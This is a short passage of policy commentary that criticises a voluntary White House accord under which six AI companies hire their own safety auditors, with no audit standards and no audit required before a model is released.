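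This improves on 2023 in one respect. The White House has published dates, so journalists can ask each company on 1 January whether it has an auditor. But the Accord is still voluntary, and the six companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to legal standards and can be sued or lose their licences. No comparable standards exist for auditing AI safety.

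The commitment is also weaker than Altman's 2023 recommendation, because it doesn't require an audit before release. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI could sign a contract on December 31 and release its next model before the auditor starts work.
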